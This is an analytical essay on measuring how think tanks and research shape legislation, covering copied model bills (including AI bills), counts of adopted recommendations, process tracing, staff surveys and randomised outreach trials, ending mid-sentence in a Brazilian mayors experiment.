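In *Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?* (2014), Hertel-Fernandez used a leaked ALEC document listing 231 laws that the group claimed states had enacted from its models in 1995. Nobody had checked the wording of those laws against the models, but the list is useful for comparing states. A statistical model that controlled for ideology and for ties to business and labour predicted that a state would enact about 14 ALEC bills if its legislators spent the least time on policy, and about two if they spent the most. Legislatures with little money for staff also enacted more of the bills, especially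 if they were conservative.

Hertel-Fernandez concludes that ALEC supplies drafting and research that these legislators would otherwise lack. The study does not establish cause, but the pattern is what one would expect if ready-made text helped bills advance among people who already liked the idea. Tommy Thompson, a former governor of Wisconsin, recalled that as a legislator he would take ideas home from ALEC meetings, "disguise them a little bit, and declare that 'It's mine.'"

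Text matching has trouble detecting disguised copying, and the wider the search, the more it has to rely on close copies. In 2019 *USA Today* and the *Arizona Republic*, working with the Center for Public Integrity, a nonprofit newsroom, reported that state legislators had introduced at least 10,000 bills over eight years that were almost entirely copied from model bills, and that more than 2,100 of them became law. The newspapers had compared nearly a million bills with over 2,100 models that reporters had collected from websites, news coverage and interviews. They scored each pair by the length and number of the word strings the two texts shared, and counted only scores of 80 or more out of 100.

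By that measure about 1% of bills were copies. The true share must be higher. In its account of the method, the Center for Public Integrity estimates that another 10,000 bills below the cut-off probably borrowed from a model, and the search missed any bill that took the idea but reworded it. Reporters also could not collect models that groups keep private. Kim, Griggs and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Bill Similarity with Annotated and Augmented Corpora of Bills*, built a training set of 4,721 hand-labelled pairs of bill passages because older matching methods handle paraphrase and reordering poorly, and both are common in legal drafting.

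Legislators are not always able to fill the gaps. The reporters interviewed more than 50 sponsors of copied bills, and half said they knew they had sponsored model legislation. Another 20 said they did not know the source or claimed to have written at least part of the bill. One Pennsylvania representative had put his name to 72 copied bills and was stunned to hear it. (He was the main sponsor of only one of them; his colleagues' memos asking for co-sponsors did not say who had written the bills.)

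Some of these models came from think tanks. The Goldwater Institute in Arizona wrote a bill on free speech at universities that legislators introduced in 13 states, and it became law in Arizona and North Carolina. Goldwater also promoted "Right to Try" laws, which let dying patients ask for unapproved drugs. They passed in 41 states and then in Congress. But according to the Center for Public Integrity, the campaign began when a chain of cancer hospitals approached Goldwater, and the hospitals' consultant came up with the name. Anyone who traced the laws only as far as Goldwater would therefore credit the wrong party with the idea.

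A model bill can also start as a state law. Florida passed a "Stand Your Ground" law, which lets people use deadly force without first trying to retreat, and ALEC then turned the idea into a model for other states. LSE's *How states plagiarize interest group model bills on many issues* combined text matching with network analysis to find out whether states were borrowing from each other or from the interest groups. The same question is worth asking of any match, because both documents may have taken the shared passage from somewhere else.

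Similar wording can also come from similar views. Linder, Desmarais and colleagues (2018), in *Text as Policy*, tested a matching algorithm on 500,000 state bills and found high text reuse between sponsors with similar ideologies. They took this as a sign that the method works, and it probably is. It also means legislators tend to borrow from people they agree with, so a match alone does not show that the text changed anyone's mind.

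### Copied AI bills

There is now one such study of AI legislation. Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy*, compared 1,804 state and federal bills from January 2023 to mid-April 2025 with three model bills. One reportedly came from Workday, which sells human resources software, one from the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, and one from ALEC. They called a bill "highly similar" if at least ten sentences of a model bill had close matches in it.

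| Model bill | 2023 | 2024 | 2025, to mid-April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers' Committee | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Workday | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| ALEC | 0 | 2 | 2 |

That makes 25 matches, or at most 1.4% of the bills. Three model bills are a tiny sample of what outside groups send to legislators, so the low figure doesn't mean that these groups write little AI legislation. All three came from organisations with a direct interest or a cause, and the study did not compare any bill with a research report. One of the study's publishers, the American Civil Liberties Union, had endorsed a matching bill in Congress, the AI Civil Rights Act of 2024, though this doesn't affect the count.

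Four of the matching bills in the first row date from 2023, although the Lawyers' Committee didn't release its model until December of that year. Pham and colleagues used the latest version of each bill, so some may have picked up the model's language later. The committee's drafters may also have taken language from existing bills.

The number of bills traced to Workday's model bill depends on the cut-off for similarity. CWA (2026), a communications workers' union, cites an advocacy group's count of similar bills in at least 11 states, while Pham and colleagues found close matches in six. Connecticut is on the union's list but missed Pham and colleagues' threshold. However, The Record, a news site, found key language in the Connecticut bill that was nearly identical to Workday's. The bill's sponsor, James Maroney, told the site that he had considered Workday's ideas after the company's executives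 sent him their model. The threshold therefore excludes the bill with the best evidence of contact but includes others whose sponsors, on the public evidence, are not known to have heard from Workday.

The clearest case of an outside document reaching official AI policy concerns schools. Memon, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education*, read the guidance that education departments in 35 states and Puerto Rico had issued on AI in schools. Some states reproduced the model guidance of a nonprofit, TeachAI, almost word for word, and 78% of the documents cited it. They also found that what the guidance covered was unrelated to a state's politics or resources. This differs from Hertel-Fernandez's finding about ALEC, perhaps because few people had strong partisan views about AI in classrooms. But departments can issue guidance without a vote, so it is probably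 easier than a law for an outside group to write.

Even there, some resemblance would have appeared without any copying. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (2026) notes that the public lists governments keep of their AI systems may look alike because officials face the same administrative problems, or because there are only so many ways to describe an AI system.

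### Counting adopted recommendations

Most reports contain no legal text to match against a law, so their publishers count adopted recommendations instead. The best-known example is the Heritage Foundation's *Mandate for Leadership*, which offered the incoming Reagan administration about 2,000 recommendations in 1981. Heritage says that the administration had carried out or begun about 60% of them by the end of its first year. In 2018 it said that the Trump administration had embraced 64% of 334 recommendations.

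Both figures depend on generous definitions. "Begun" could cover anything from a bill before Congress to a memo, and the 2018 figure included proposals that were still under consideration. A count also gives a small change to a grant programme the same weight as a large tax cut. Heritage did the counting itself, and it raises money on its reputation for influence.

Even a strict, independent count of adopted recommendations would not show how many the book caused. Reagan had campaigned on lower taxes and higher defence spending before it came out, and conservatives wrote it for a conservative president, so many of its recommendations would have matched his policies even if nobody in the White House had read it. If a government adopts 60 of a report's 100 recommendations but had already planned 50 of them, the report changed at most ten decisions. A rival institute that persuaded the government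 to adopt 15 proposals it had not wanted would have had more influence, with only a quarter as many adoptions.

Project 2025, a Heritage-led effort to prepare for the next conservative president, published a new *Mandate for Leadership* in 2023. In January 2025, after Trump returned to office, *Time* magazine reported that nearly two-thirds of his first executive actions matched or partly matched the book's proposals. That figure is a share of the president's actions, while Heritage's older figures are shares of its recommendations, so they aren't comparable. A 900-page book covering most of the federal government will also have something in common with most of what a president of the same party does. The volunteer-run Project 2025 Tracker instead marks each of the book's objectives as done, in progress or not started, which makes it easier to see what the administration has ignored.

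Trump said during the campaign that he knew nothing about Project 2025. It could still have had influence, since his staff might have read it, and some of them had written it. Russell Vought wrote the chapter on the president's executive office and then became director of the White House budget office. When his office does what his chapter recommended, that isn't evidence that the chapter persuaded anyone, because he might have done the same things without writing it.

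In an interview about his book *Partisan Policy Networks*, the political scientist Zachary Albert gives a better-documented example, Heritage's database of voter fraud. In 2017 it listed 1,071 cases from a period in which Americans cast more than three billion votes in federal elections. State legislators then introduced voting restrictions whose language mirrored or copied Heritage's proposals, and members of Congress also cited the database. Copied language is stronger evidence of influence than a shared policy, because a legislator who simply agreed with Heritage would have no reason to use its phrases. But Albert also describes such organisations as trusted party allies that officials return to repeatedly. A close alliance makes both influence and independent agreement more likely, so a high count of adopted proposals is weak evidence of influence.

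A more useful count would leave out anything the government had already promised. Scoring a rival group's proposals the same way would also show how often a government adopts ideas of that general kind. Neither step is difficult, but a think tank has little reason to do work that would lower its own score.

### Testing one law at a time

Process tracing is the search for evidence that each link between a report and a law should have left. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera named four kinds of test for this evidence, which differ in how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true and how likely it would be if the claim were false.

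| Test | Example | If the evidence turns up | If it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoop | The report came out before the drafters settled the text | The claim survives but gains little | The claim fails |
| Smoking gun | The sponsor's office asked staff to copy the report's clause | The claim becomes much more likely | The claim loses little, as most such requests leave no record |
| Straw in the wind | The sponsor praised the report in a speech | The claim gains a little | The claim loses a little |
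| Doubly decisive | A complete drafting file names the report as the clause's source | The claim is nearly certain | If the file names another source, the claim is nearly dead |

In March 2017, the office of Robin Vos, speaker of the Wisconsin Assembly, emailed a document to the legislature's drafting staff and asked for it to be "drafted as stated", according to reporting for the 2019 count. The document contained Goldwater's campus speech bill, so there is no real doubt about where the text came from. The email doesn't show whether Vos would have wanted some other bill on campus speech without Goldwater. The bill didn't pass, but the state's university system later adopted rules that included its ideas.

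Most evidence is weaker than that. In an invented example, a think tank recommends that hospitals report serious errors by diagnostic software to the state, with an exemption for hospitals that have fewer than 50 beds. Seven months later, the legislature passes a reporting law. Before reading the text, an investigator thinks there is a 30% chance that the report shaped the law. The investigator then finds the 50-bed exemption in it. The chance of finding that clause was 80% if the report shaped the law and 20% if it did not, since drafters might have chosen 50 beds for other reasons.

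Imagine 100 cases like this one. The report mattered in 30 of them, and the clause appears in 24 of those. It did not matter in the other 70, but the clause appears in 14 of them anyway. So the clause appears in 38 cases altogether, and the report mattered in 24 of the 38, or 63%. Written as a formula (Bayes' rule), this is:

(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.24 / 0.38 ≈ 0.63

Finding the clause roughly doubles the investigator's estimate that the report mattered, to 63%, which leaves a 37% chance that it made no difference. If the clause had been missing, the estimate would have fallen to about 10%. Praise for the report in the sponsor's press release would add little. If sponsors praise a report half the time when it mattered and 40% of the time when it did not, the estimate rises only to 68%. An email like the Wisconsin one would add far more. If the chance of finding one is 30%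 when a report mattered and 1% when it did not, the clause and the email together would raise the estimate to 98%.

The result is only as accurate as the guesses that go into it. If the state already exempts hospitals with fewer than 50 beds from several other rules, the clause is much less distinctive. If its chance of appearing without the report were 0.5 instead of 0.2, belief would rise only to 41%. A good investigator will therefore spend as much time looking for other sources of the clause as looking for signs of the report. The calculation also assumes that each piece of evidence is independent, so a press release and a newspaper article that both repeat the think tank's own account should count once.

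Process tracing also does not settle what "mattered" means. The investigator in the invented case may be nearly certain that the 50-bed exemption came from the report, and still not know whether the legislature would have passed a reporting law without the report. Establishing that is the hardest of the four steps from report to law. Nor can anyone generalise from one case, especially as scholars tend to pick laws already credited to a famous report. Good reports that led to nothing get less attention, and it is impossible to say how often reports succeed without counting them.

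The method also needs records. It suits a law like California's SB 53 on frontier AI, which followed a published expert report and went through public drafts. It works much less well when the influence may have come through a private phone call between a think tank and a committee aide. Such calls seldom leave a trace, so finding none is almost as likely if the call happened as if it didn't. An investigator who starts out thinking there is a 30% chance that the call happened will still be close to 30% after a year of finding nothing in the archives.

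## What do legislators and their staff say they use?

Researchers have surveyed and interviewed congressional staff, state legislators and federal officials about where they get information and how they use it. Their answers can cover influences that citation counts miss, such as unrecorded phone calls, private briefings and half-remembered articles. But most people who receive the surveys don't respond, and those who do may give answers that make them look good.

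### Credibility and party

Rich drew on a 1997 survey in which congressional staff and journalists rated think tanks for influence, credibility and ideology, and compared the influence ratings with those from a 1993 survey. The influence and credibility ratings can differ, because an aide can think an institute is powerful without believing its numbers. Drawing also on 135 interviews, Rich concluded that the known leanings of many think tanks, especially the newer ones that seek publicity, had made public officials trust experts in general less.

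Officials kept using the experts anyway. In *Political Credibility*, a chapter of the same book, Rich describes a common belief among Washington insiders that nobody can "play in the policy game" without a study to point to. An aide who needs such a study may prefer a friendly source to a neutral one. In *More than Mere Access*, Furnas, LaPira and colleagues (2023) showed 436 congressional staffers invented requests from outside groups, and the staffers were more likely to use information from a think tank that shared their politics. Staff can distrust think tanks in general and still rely on the ones on their own side.

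Furnas and colleagues also measured trust in scientists as a possible reason Democratic committees cite more science. They surveyed roughly 3,500 people who work in and around American politics, including congressional staff, civil servants, lobbyists, journalists, judges and company executives. Among Democrats, 96.0% at least partly trusted scientists to produce unbiased and accurate knowledge, compared with 63.7% of Republicans. 44.1% of Democrats and 9.9% of Republicans trusted them completely. The gap between the parties was similar on questions about scientists' usefulness, their role in informing the public and their advice to officials.

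Scientific institutions fared no better with Republicans. In the survey, 61.2% of Democrats and 22.8% of Republicans rated the National Academies, which advise the federal government on science, "very trustworthy" on policy. For the American Association for the Advancement of Science, which publishes *Science*, the figures were 40.7% and 8.2%. An endorsement from either body will therefore impress Democrats much more than Republicans. Still, most Republicans surveyed trusted scientists to some extent, and Republicans in this survey trusted scientists more than Republican voters did in a parallel survey of about 1,000 likely voters.

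These averages cover many occupations, including judges and chief executives, who have little to do with drafting bills. Trust also doesn't guarantee use, since an aide may trust scientists completely and never have time to read their work.

### Time, contacts and live bills

In 1971 Paul Weyrich, then an aide to a Republican senator, received a careful analysis of the government's supersonic transport programme from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank. It arrived days after the Senate had voted. Rich tells this in *Policy Influence* as the origin story of the Heritage Foundation, which Weyrich later co-founded.

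Survey answers support the complaint about timing. Issues in Science and Technology's *Washington's Media Maze* describes a National Journal survey, published online in 2011, of congressional staff, federal officials and other Washington insiders. Asked where they would look for information they needed within two hours, a common deadline in Congress, most named major news sites and an internet search, and only about 10% named an academic expert. Given a couple of days, about 65% named think tanks and academic experts.

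According to the same article, relevance to a current bill matters so much because staff mostly have time only for questions that Congress is actively debating. They are unlikely to read a report on anything else when it comes out. Once a subject is on the agenda, they often struggle to get as much information as they want, and old research can be new to them. That fits Kingdon's advice to have the solution ready beforehand. It also suggests that a think tank should send its report again when a bill appears, even if the report is two years old.

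The demand for short documents probably has the same cause. The 2017 Congressional Capacity Survey and its 2019 repeat found that the average legislative staffer works on two to six subjects every day. Someone with that workload and a two-hour deadline doesn't have time to read a 90-page report.

Staff also care about who gives them information. Kirshenbaum's *Exploring the Self-Perceived Role of Senior Legislative Staffers in Decision-Making* (2024) reviews a 2018 study by Petty and colleagues of how congressional staff handled information on water policy. The researchers sorted what staff told them into three themes: building a network of trusted contacts (49.6%), serving the interests of relevant stakeholders (33.8%), and getting results (16.6%). In Kirshenbaum's own interviews, senior staff from both parties prioritized the positions of party leaders and industry lobbyists over those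 of academic scientists and universities.

Other surveys rank the sources differently. In GW Today's *Credibility on Capitol Hill*, staff ranked the Congressional Research Service as their most valuable source. The Public Affairs Council, an association for public affairs professionals, surveyed 173 congressional and federal staff in 2019, and 81% rated reports from prominent think tanks as effective. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what staff were asked. People asked "Where would you look?" tend to name reference sources such as the Congressional Research Service, whereas Kirshenbaum's interviewees were talking about whose views count when an office takes a position. An office could look things up in a think tank's reports without giving its views much weight.

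### Too little research or too much?

The most cited review of this subject is *A systematic review of barriers to and facilitators of the use of evidence by policymakers* (2014), by Oliver, Innvær and colleagues. They found 145 studies published since an earlier review, most of them about health policy. The most common barriers were poor access to good, relevant research and research that arrived too late. The most common aids were collaboration between researchers and policymakers, and better relationships and skills. The earlier review had found much the same. Oliver and colleagues noted that few of the studies clearly defined "policy", "evidence" or "policymaker", and that few had data on how policy was made.

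How often people mention a barrier doesn't show how much it matters. Officials who ignore research for political reasons may find it easier to tell an interviewer that the research was hard to get. The review by Ouimet, Beaumier and colleagues is more relevant to legislatures, and it found mostly symbolic or tactical use of research, which better access would not necessarily change.

In a survey of senior congressional aides described in Brookings' *Congress has a capacity problem*, those satisfied with their access to nonpartisan expertise outnumbered those dissatisfied by 49 percentage points, though few were enthusiastic. On Congress's technology, the dissatisfied outnumbered the satisfied by 23 points. One aide interviewed for the William T. Grant Foundation's *Conceptual Use of Research Evidence May Be More Common Than You Think* said she was often inundated with research when she took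 up a new issue. If she is typical, another report won't help aides unless someone they trust recommends it.

Congressional offices often use committee staff to evaluate technical information and to connect them with experts, according to interviews and surveys of current and former staff, scientists and lobbyists by the Belfer Center, a policy research centre at Harvard. California's legislature seems to work in a similar way. Interviewees in *Perspectives of California Legislators on Institutional Barriers and Facilitators* thought that nonpartisan research was used mostly in policy committees and far too little in the rest of the process. Of the 24 people interviewed, 21 worked in legislators' offices, and 15 of those were in Democratic ones, so the findings may apply less to Republicans.

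### New ideas or ammunition

The aide who felt inundated said she looked for research mainly to give her team a new way of thinking about an issue. The foundation's researchers interviewed federal policymakers about childhood obesity, which Congress worked on from 2000 to 2014. They argue that this conceptual use of research is more common than people suppose.

In *Science communication poses barriers in Congress for evidence based policymaking*, Akerlof, Lemos and colleagues (2024) studied legislative staff and the science and engineering fellows who spend a year in congressional offices. They found that offices most often used scientific information to support positions they already held. A balanced summary is not useful to an office that wants such support, even if the summary is timely and well written.

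The subject may explain some of the difference. Congress had little settled policy on childhood obesity in 2000, whereas most of what reaches a staffer concerns bills on which the member already has a view. If the subject does matter, AI research had its best chance of conceptual use while most members had no position on AI, and that chance shrinks as parties and industries take sides. The two studies also used different methods, and an aide describing her work to a foundation that promotes research use has some reason to present herself as open-minded.

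### What national security officials find useful

Paul Avey and Michael Desch surveyed a different group about academic work: senior officials who had handled national security under Bill Clinton and both Presidents Bush. LSE's *What do policymakers want* (2014) reports that 234 out of 915 replied. According to *Which Methodologies Are Useful for Policy-Making* (Esarey, 2014), the officials found quantitative analysis, formal modelling (which represents behaviour in equations) and operations research less useful than case studies.

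The gap between what scholars produced and what officials wanted was widest among the highest-ranking officials, and it tended to be wider among the more educated ones. Avey and Desch suggest that people who know advanced techniques see their limits as well as their promise. The LSE article takes this to mean that officials believe experts less the more they know about a subject. That goes beyond the data, because an official can doubt that a regression will help with a decision without doubting the person who ran it.

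Good Authority's *Measuring what policymakers want from academics* calls the survey the best measure of its kind but notes that most respondents were senior Defense Department officials, although junior officials across the government also use scholarship. The survey did not target members of Congress or their staff. Staff who cover six subjects probably have even less patience with equations than a career defence official. If they share the preference for case studies, they may absorb a detailed account of one AI incident more easily than a table of benchmark scores, even when the table is better evidence.

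### AI and chatbots

In September 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026) applied the survey method to AI policy. The think tank worried that the national conversation about AI was "breathless in industry, ponderous in government" and wanted to learn what decision-makers believe AI can do. Mauro (2026), in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, describes questions about AI's abilities and about how officials weigh risks, such as losing control of advanced systems, against the pressure to deploy them. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter limits on advanced AI, supported the work.

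The survey's findings on what officials believe about AI don't show whether those beliefs came from research, company briefings, the news or using the products. With 111 respondents, the survey is also too small to support many conclusions about any one agency or about Congress.

Most of the other surveys predate ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so they cannot show how staff use chatbots for research. In the 2011 answers, staff with two hours to spare turned to an internet search. A chatbot now does the same job faster, so it has probably taken over many of those questions. That would make influence harder to trace, because an aide might read a chatbot's summary of a think tank's report without opening the report, and remember only asking the chatbot. The think tank would see neither a download nor a citation. Think tanks would also benefit from publishing research on the open web in plain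 text, since a chatbot is less likely to find a report behind a paywall.

### How far to believe the answers

Few of the people researchers contact reply. The Legislative Branch Capacity Working Group's *Congressional Capacity Survey* went to 8,485 Washington staff in late 2017 and got 441 replies. LegBranch's *Staff have the skills to assist Congress, but they need more resources* (2018) reports that 525 of the more than 12,000 people contacted in a survey of staff in the same Congress replied. For *Audience segmentation to disseminate behavioral health evidence to legislators*, researchers contacted each state legislator up to 29 times by letter, email and phone, and did not let staff answer for them.

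The Legislative Use of Research Survey, developed at Penn State, had a better response rate. *Pulling back the curtain* (Long, Smith and colleagues, 2021) reports that 50.8% of the congressional staff who were emailed cold replied, and compares this with 9% to 15% in earlier studies. But only 64% of those who replied agreed to take the survey, so the comparable figure is about a third. That is still a good rate for a survey of congressional staff, and it took persistent emailing.

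| Survey | Who answered | Share of those asked |
|---|---|---|
| Legislative Branch Capacity Working Group, 2017 | 441 congressional staff | 5% |
| LegBranch, 2017–2018 | 525 congressional staff | just over 4% |
| Long and colleagues | 80 congressional staff | about 33% |
| *Audience segmentation to disseminate behavioral health evidence to legislators*, 2017 | 475 state legislators | 16% |
| Avey and Desch | 234 senior national security officials | 26% |
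| TRIP's *Policymaker Report 2022* (2023), a later wave of Avey and Desch's survey | 291 security, trade and development officials | 8% |

The Capacity Survey has a stated margin of error of 4.5 percentage points. That margin is valid only if the 441 respondents were a random sample of all staff, but they chose to reply. Suppose that 300 of every 1,000 staff regularly read think tank reports, and that these readers are more willing to help researchers. If 10% of the readers and 5% of everyone else reply, the survey gets 30 readers and 35 others. It would then report that 46% of staff read think tank reports, when the true figure is 30%. That error is more than three times the stated margin, and a larger sample with the same response rates would not reduce it.

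Interview samples can also be unrepresentative. Kirshenbaum, a former Senate science fellow, found interviewees partly through friends and contacts on Capitol Hill, which probably made the answers franker but the group less typical. Kirshenbaum also cites Steiman and Suhay's study of 20 researchers who had interviewed people in Congress. The obstacles they described included offices that ban staff from taking part in research.

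People who do respond to surveys may give the answer that sounds respectable. In the GW Today survey, only 2% of respondents said that a lobbyist's powerful reputation, or a political donation to the member, was important in getting access. That figure is hard to take at face value, since few aides would admit to selling access.

A list experiment avoids some of this embarrassment. Researchers show half the respondents a list of, for example, four harmless statements, and the other half the same list with an awkward one added. Respondents say only how many statements are true of them, not which ones. If the first group averages 1.8 and the second 2.2, about 40% of the second group must have counted the awkward statement. In *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress*, Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes (2022) used this method on senior congressional staff. It would work just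 as well for questions about research use, with a statement such as "I have cited a study that I had not read".

Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues also asked senior staff what their constituents thought about policy issues and compared the answers with constituents' actual opinions. Staff were systematically wrong, and those who relied more on conservative and business groups for policy information made larger errors. This is better evidence of influence than staff's own accounts of what influences them, although staff who already misjudged their constituents may have preferred those groups.

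The Legislative Use of Research Survey addresses a different weakness, vague questions. Its 68 items cover how staff use research, how much they value it, how often they deal with researchers, and where they get information. Using factor analysis, Long and colleagues found that answers to items meant to measure the same thing were correlated, so the survey measures something consistently. It could still be measuring how much staff like to be seen using research. *Opportunities to improve policy dissemination by tailoring communication materials* acknowledges a similar limitation in its telephone survey of state legislators, which recorded what legislators said they prioritised, not how they acted.

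The last difficulty is that people may not remember which research they used. Weiss's officials absorbed ideas without noticing the source, and turnover makes this problem worse in Congress. According to the Capacity Surveys, the average staffer has worked there for 3.1 years, and 43% planned to leave before the end of the two-year Congress they were working in. When a bill takes six years to pass, many of the aides who read the research behind it will have left before anyone surveys them.

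## Does bringing research to policymakers change what they do?

Surveys of what staff remember and citations in what they write can't show what they would have done without the research. Several teams have tried to find out through experiments, bringing research to randomly chosen policymakers and comparing what they do next with what the policymakers who weren't chosen do.

### Why random assignment helps

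Suppose a think tank holds briefings on child welfare, and 40% of the offices that attend later mention research in a bill, compared with 20% of those that don't. The briefings may still have had no effect, because the aides who attended probably cared about research already. A statistician can adjust for party and seniority, but not for this prior interest, because nobody has measured it.

If the think tank instead picks by lottery which interested offices to brief, the two groups will have roughly equal numbers of curious aides and be similar in everything else that might matter. The offices that aren't picked then give a rough estimate of what the others would have done without a briefing. Chance can still put more offices with curious aides in one group. The standard error measures how large these differences tend to be, and an effect less than about twice its standard error could easily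 be due to chance.

### Ninety-six congressional offices

In 2021 Crowley, Scott and colleagues, in *Lawmakers Use of Scientific Evidence Can Be Improved*, reported what they believed was the first randomised trial of a way to increase Congress's use of research. They enrolled 96 offices and 226 researchers and drew lots within each group. (This is the trial that *Improving the Influence of Evidence in Policy Creation* observed from the inside and described as having 80 offices.)

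A trained associate met staff in each treated office, usually in person, and asked what they were working on in child and family policy and what evidence they needed. The team then found researchers with relevant expertise, taught them how Congress works and what counts as lobbying, and brought them in to meet the staff. Offices could then ask for fact sheets, witnesses or comments on draft wording. Control offices received publicly available material, and control researchers received a standard training course. The trial therefore tested what connecting staff with researchers personally adds to sending documents.

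*Shifting the paradigm of research-to-policy impact* reports that ten offices made 79 requests in an earlier pilot. The most common request, at 37%, was for a review of ways to prevent a problem, according to *Bridging Public Health Research and State-Level Policy*.

About six months after a first survey, staff in the treated offices rated research 7% more valuable for understanding issues than control staff did (p = 0.04). The team found no difference in how much staff valued research for making specific decisions or for defending a position. This is weak evidence that attitudes changed, because three independent tests of a programme with no effect have a one-in-seven chance of producing at least one result that passes the usual 5% threshold. The ethnographers, who also co-wrote the trial, interviewed 17 policymakers and concluded that staff attitudes to evidence had not changed overall.

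The result on bills is more interesting because it doesn't depend on what staff say about themselves. In the six months after the outreach began, the offices introduced 405 bills on children and families, 108 of them with research language. The article reports that "23.30% more" of the treated offices than of the comparison offices introduced at least one bill with research language, and about 21% fewer introduced bills without it. The groups had not differed in the six months before, and they were equally likely to introduce any child and family bill. The outreach seems to have affected how offices wrote these bills but not whether they wrote any.

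This result comes from only 92 offices. The article's percentages imply that 60 of them introduced a bill with research language. Assuming equal groups, that is about 35 treated and 25 control offices if the 23.3% means percentage points, or about 33 and 27 if it means a relative increase. A trial this small can reliably detect only a gap of about 28 points or more. When a small trial finds a significant effect, the estimate is usually too high, because a modest effect reaches significance only when chance inflates the estimate. The true effect is probably smaller than the published one.

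"Research language" was also a broad category. It covered references to studies and statistics and calls for new studies, so a bill that ordered an agency to evaluate a programme counted as much as one that copied a programme with good evaluations. Members can add a call for a new study at almost no political risk. Crowley and colleagues did not measure whether any of the bills became law, whether anyone voted differently, or whether the evidence in the bills was sound.

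Crowley and Scott's later article in Issues in Science and Technology, *To Support Evidence-Based Policymaking, Bring Researchers and Policymakers Together*, reports that federal behavioural health bills that cited scientific evidence were over three times as likely to become law as those that did not. But the citations were not randomly assigned, and an office with experienced staff and a seat on the right committee probably writes better-documented bills and also gets more of them passed. So this figure and the trial's result do not together show that outreach triples a bill's chances.

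Crowley and Scott's centre at Pennsylvania State University ran the outreach. They designed the trial, and their team recruited the offices, coded the bills and analysed the data. The university, the William T. Grant Foundation and the National Institute of Child Health and Human Development paid for it. Developers often evaluate their own new programmes, and this doesn't imply wrongdoing, but people with a stake in the programme made small decisions such as which phrases counted as research. A replication by another team would be more informative than a larger trial by the same one.

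The effect on researchers came partly from a decline in the control group, whose knowledge of lobbying rules, sense that policy work helped their research, and contact with policymakers all fell during the trial. Researchers in the programme learned more about the rules, saw more value in policy work, and had about as much contact with policymakers as before. According to the ethnographers, few of them formed lasting ties with staffers, who mostly stayed in touch with the programme's own employees. One researcher wondered whether the work simply disappeared once it reached Congress.

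### Seventy-five emails

The same group has also tested an approach that takes much less staff time than matchmaking. In *SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement*, Scott, Collier and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 3,034 state legislators on health committees, along with their staff, to receive up to 75 emails between March 2020 and March 2021. Each email came from a named researcher and linked to a one- or two-page fact sheet on a subject such as mask wearing or substance use. Another 1,016 legislators received no emails.

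Scott and colleagues then counted the legislators' social media posts about COVID-19 that contained any of about 200 research phrases. Legislators who received the emails wrote 24% more of these posts. Increases from 4% to 48% fit the data reasonably well (the 95% confidence interval), so the emails probably had an effect, but it could be tiny.

Even the central estimate is small in absolute terms. Legislators averaged 1.59 such posts with the emails and 1.36 without them over sixteen months, and about 70% wrote none. Scott and colleagues attribute 789 extra posts to the programme. It sent up to 75 emails to each of 3,034 legislators, or up to about 290 emails per extra post, not counting those sent to staff. That might still be good value, since emails cost almost nothing. But the team didn't check whether the posts were accurate, and a legislator can post a statistic without voting any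 differently.

The emails also led legislators to write fewer posts about creating new knowledge, such as calls for further studies. The article's abstract reports a 31% drop, but the results table gives a ratio of 0.31, which is a 69% drop. Scott and colleagues suggest that these legislators may have felt that enough research already existed.

### Who gives the briefing

Cosponsoring a bill, which means adding one's name to it as a public supporter, is closer to lawmaking than posting on social media. For *Legislating while Learning* (2018), Zelizer worked as an intern for the Veterans Caucus of an unnamed state legislature and briefed 76 legislators in person on bills affecting veterans. Zelizer randomly chose which bills to discuss with each legislator, then compared the legislator's support for those bills with their support for the others. Briefings raised cosponsorship by 60%. *The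 Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) later put the increase at about 5 percentage points.

Legislators who heard in a briefing that one of the bills contained a drafting error were less likely to cosponsor that bill or vote for it. This suggests that they were responding to the content of the briefings and were not simply flattered by the attention.

The circumstances favoured a large effect. None of the 579 lobbyists registered in the state represented veterans, and the legislature had abolished its joint committee on veterans' affairs. After the committee closed, the share of veterans' bills that the median House member cosponsored fell from 12.5% to 4.7%. Zelizer did not randomise the closure, so something else may have caused the fall, but the fall is consistent with legislators being short of information. Briefings had the most effect on legislators already inclined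 to support a bill and did little to win over likely opponents, so the briefings made the legislature more polarised.

Legislators who shared an office with a briefed colleague moved nearly 80% as much as if they had received the briefing themselves. This helps anyone with little time for briefings, but it may also lead experiments to understate the effect, because briefed legislators may pass the information on to the control group.

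Camp and colleagues tested in the same legislature the following year whether it mattered who gave the briefing. A caucus staffer briefed some legislators, and a disabled veteran who campaigned on these issues gave others the same information. The staffer's briefings raised cosponsorship by 4 points, while the campaigner's had no effect. The raw gap for the staffer was more than 10 points, but by chance the staffer's legislators had received more briefings on two already popular bills, and adjusting for this removed most of the gap.

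They also ran three experiments in a north-eastern state, where lobbyists for colleges emailed research on student aid and building grants to randomly chosen legislators and asked them to tweet their support. The research did not increase support in any experiment. One of the three is weak evidence, since no legislator in either group tweeted. The lobbyists also sent their material when the bills and budget items were largely settled, and expertise may matter more during drafting.

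None of these experiments used a think tank as the messenger. Legislators may see a nonpartisan institute that answers staff questions as similar to the caucus staffer, and one with a known agenda as similar to the campaigner. If so, the same report could succeed or fail depending on who delivered it. This would also help explain why staff prefer information from think tanks that share their politics.

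### Mayors and tax letters

The strongest evidence that research can change policy comes from Brazil. For *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Hjort, Moreira and colleagues ran two experiments covering 2,150 municipalities, with help from a national association that trains mayors. One tested whether mayors would adopt a policy after hearing that it worked.

The policy was a letter reminding people to pay their taxes, which had raised payment in several randomised trials. At the association's 2016 convention for newly elected mayors, the team randomly chose 881 of 1,818 mayors and invited them to an optional 45-minute session. The presenter described the letters, explained the trial results without jargon and handed out a short brief. About 38% of the invited mayors came. Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who did not know which mayors had been invited phoned the municipalities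 and asked whether they sent reminders.

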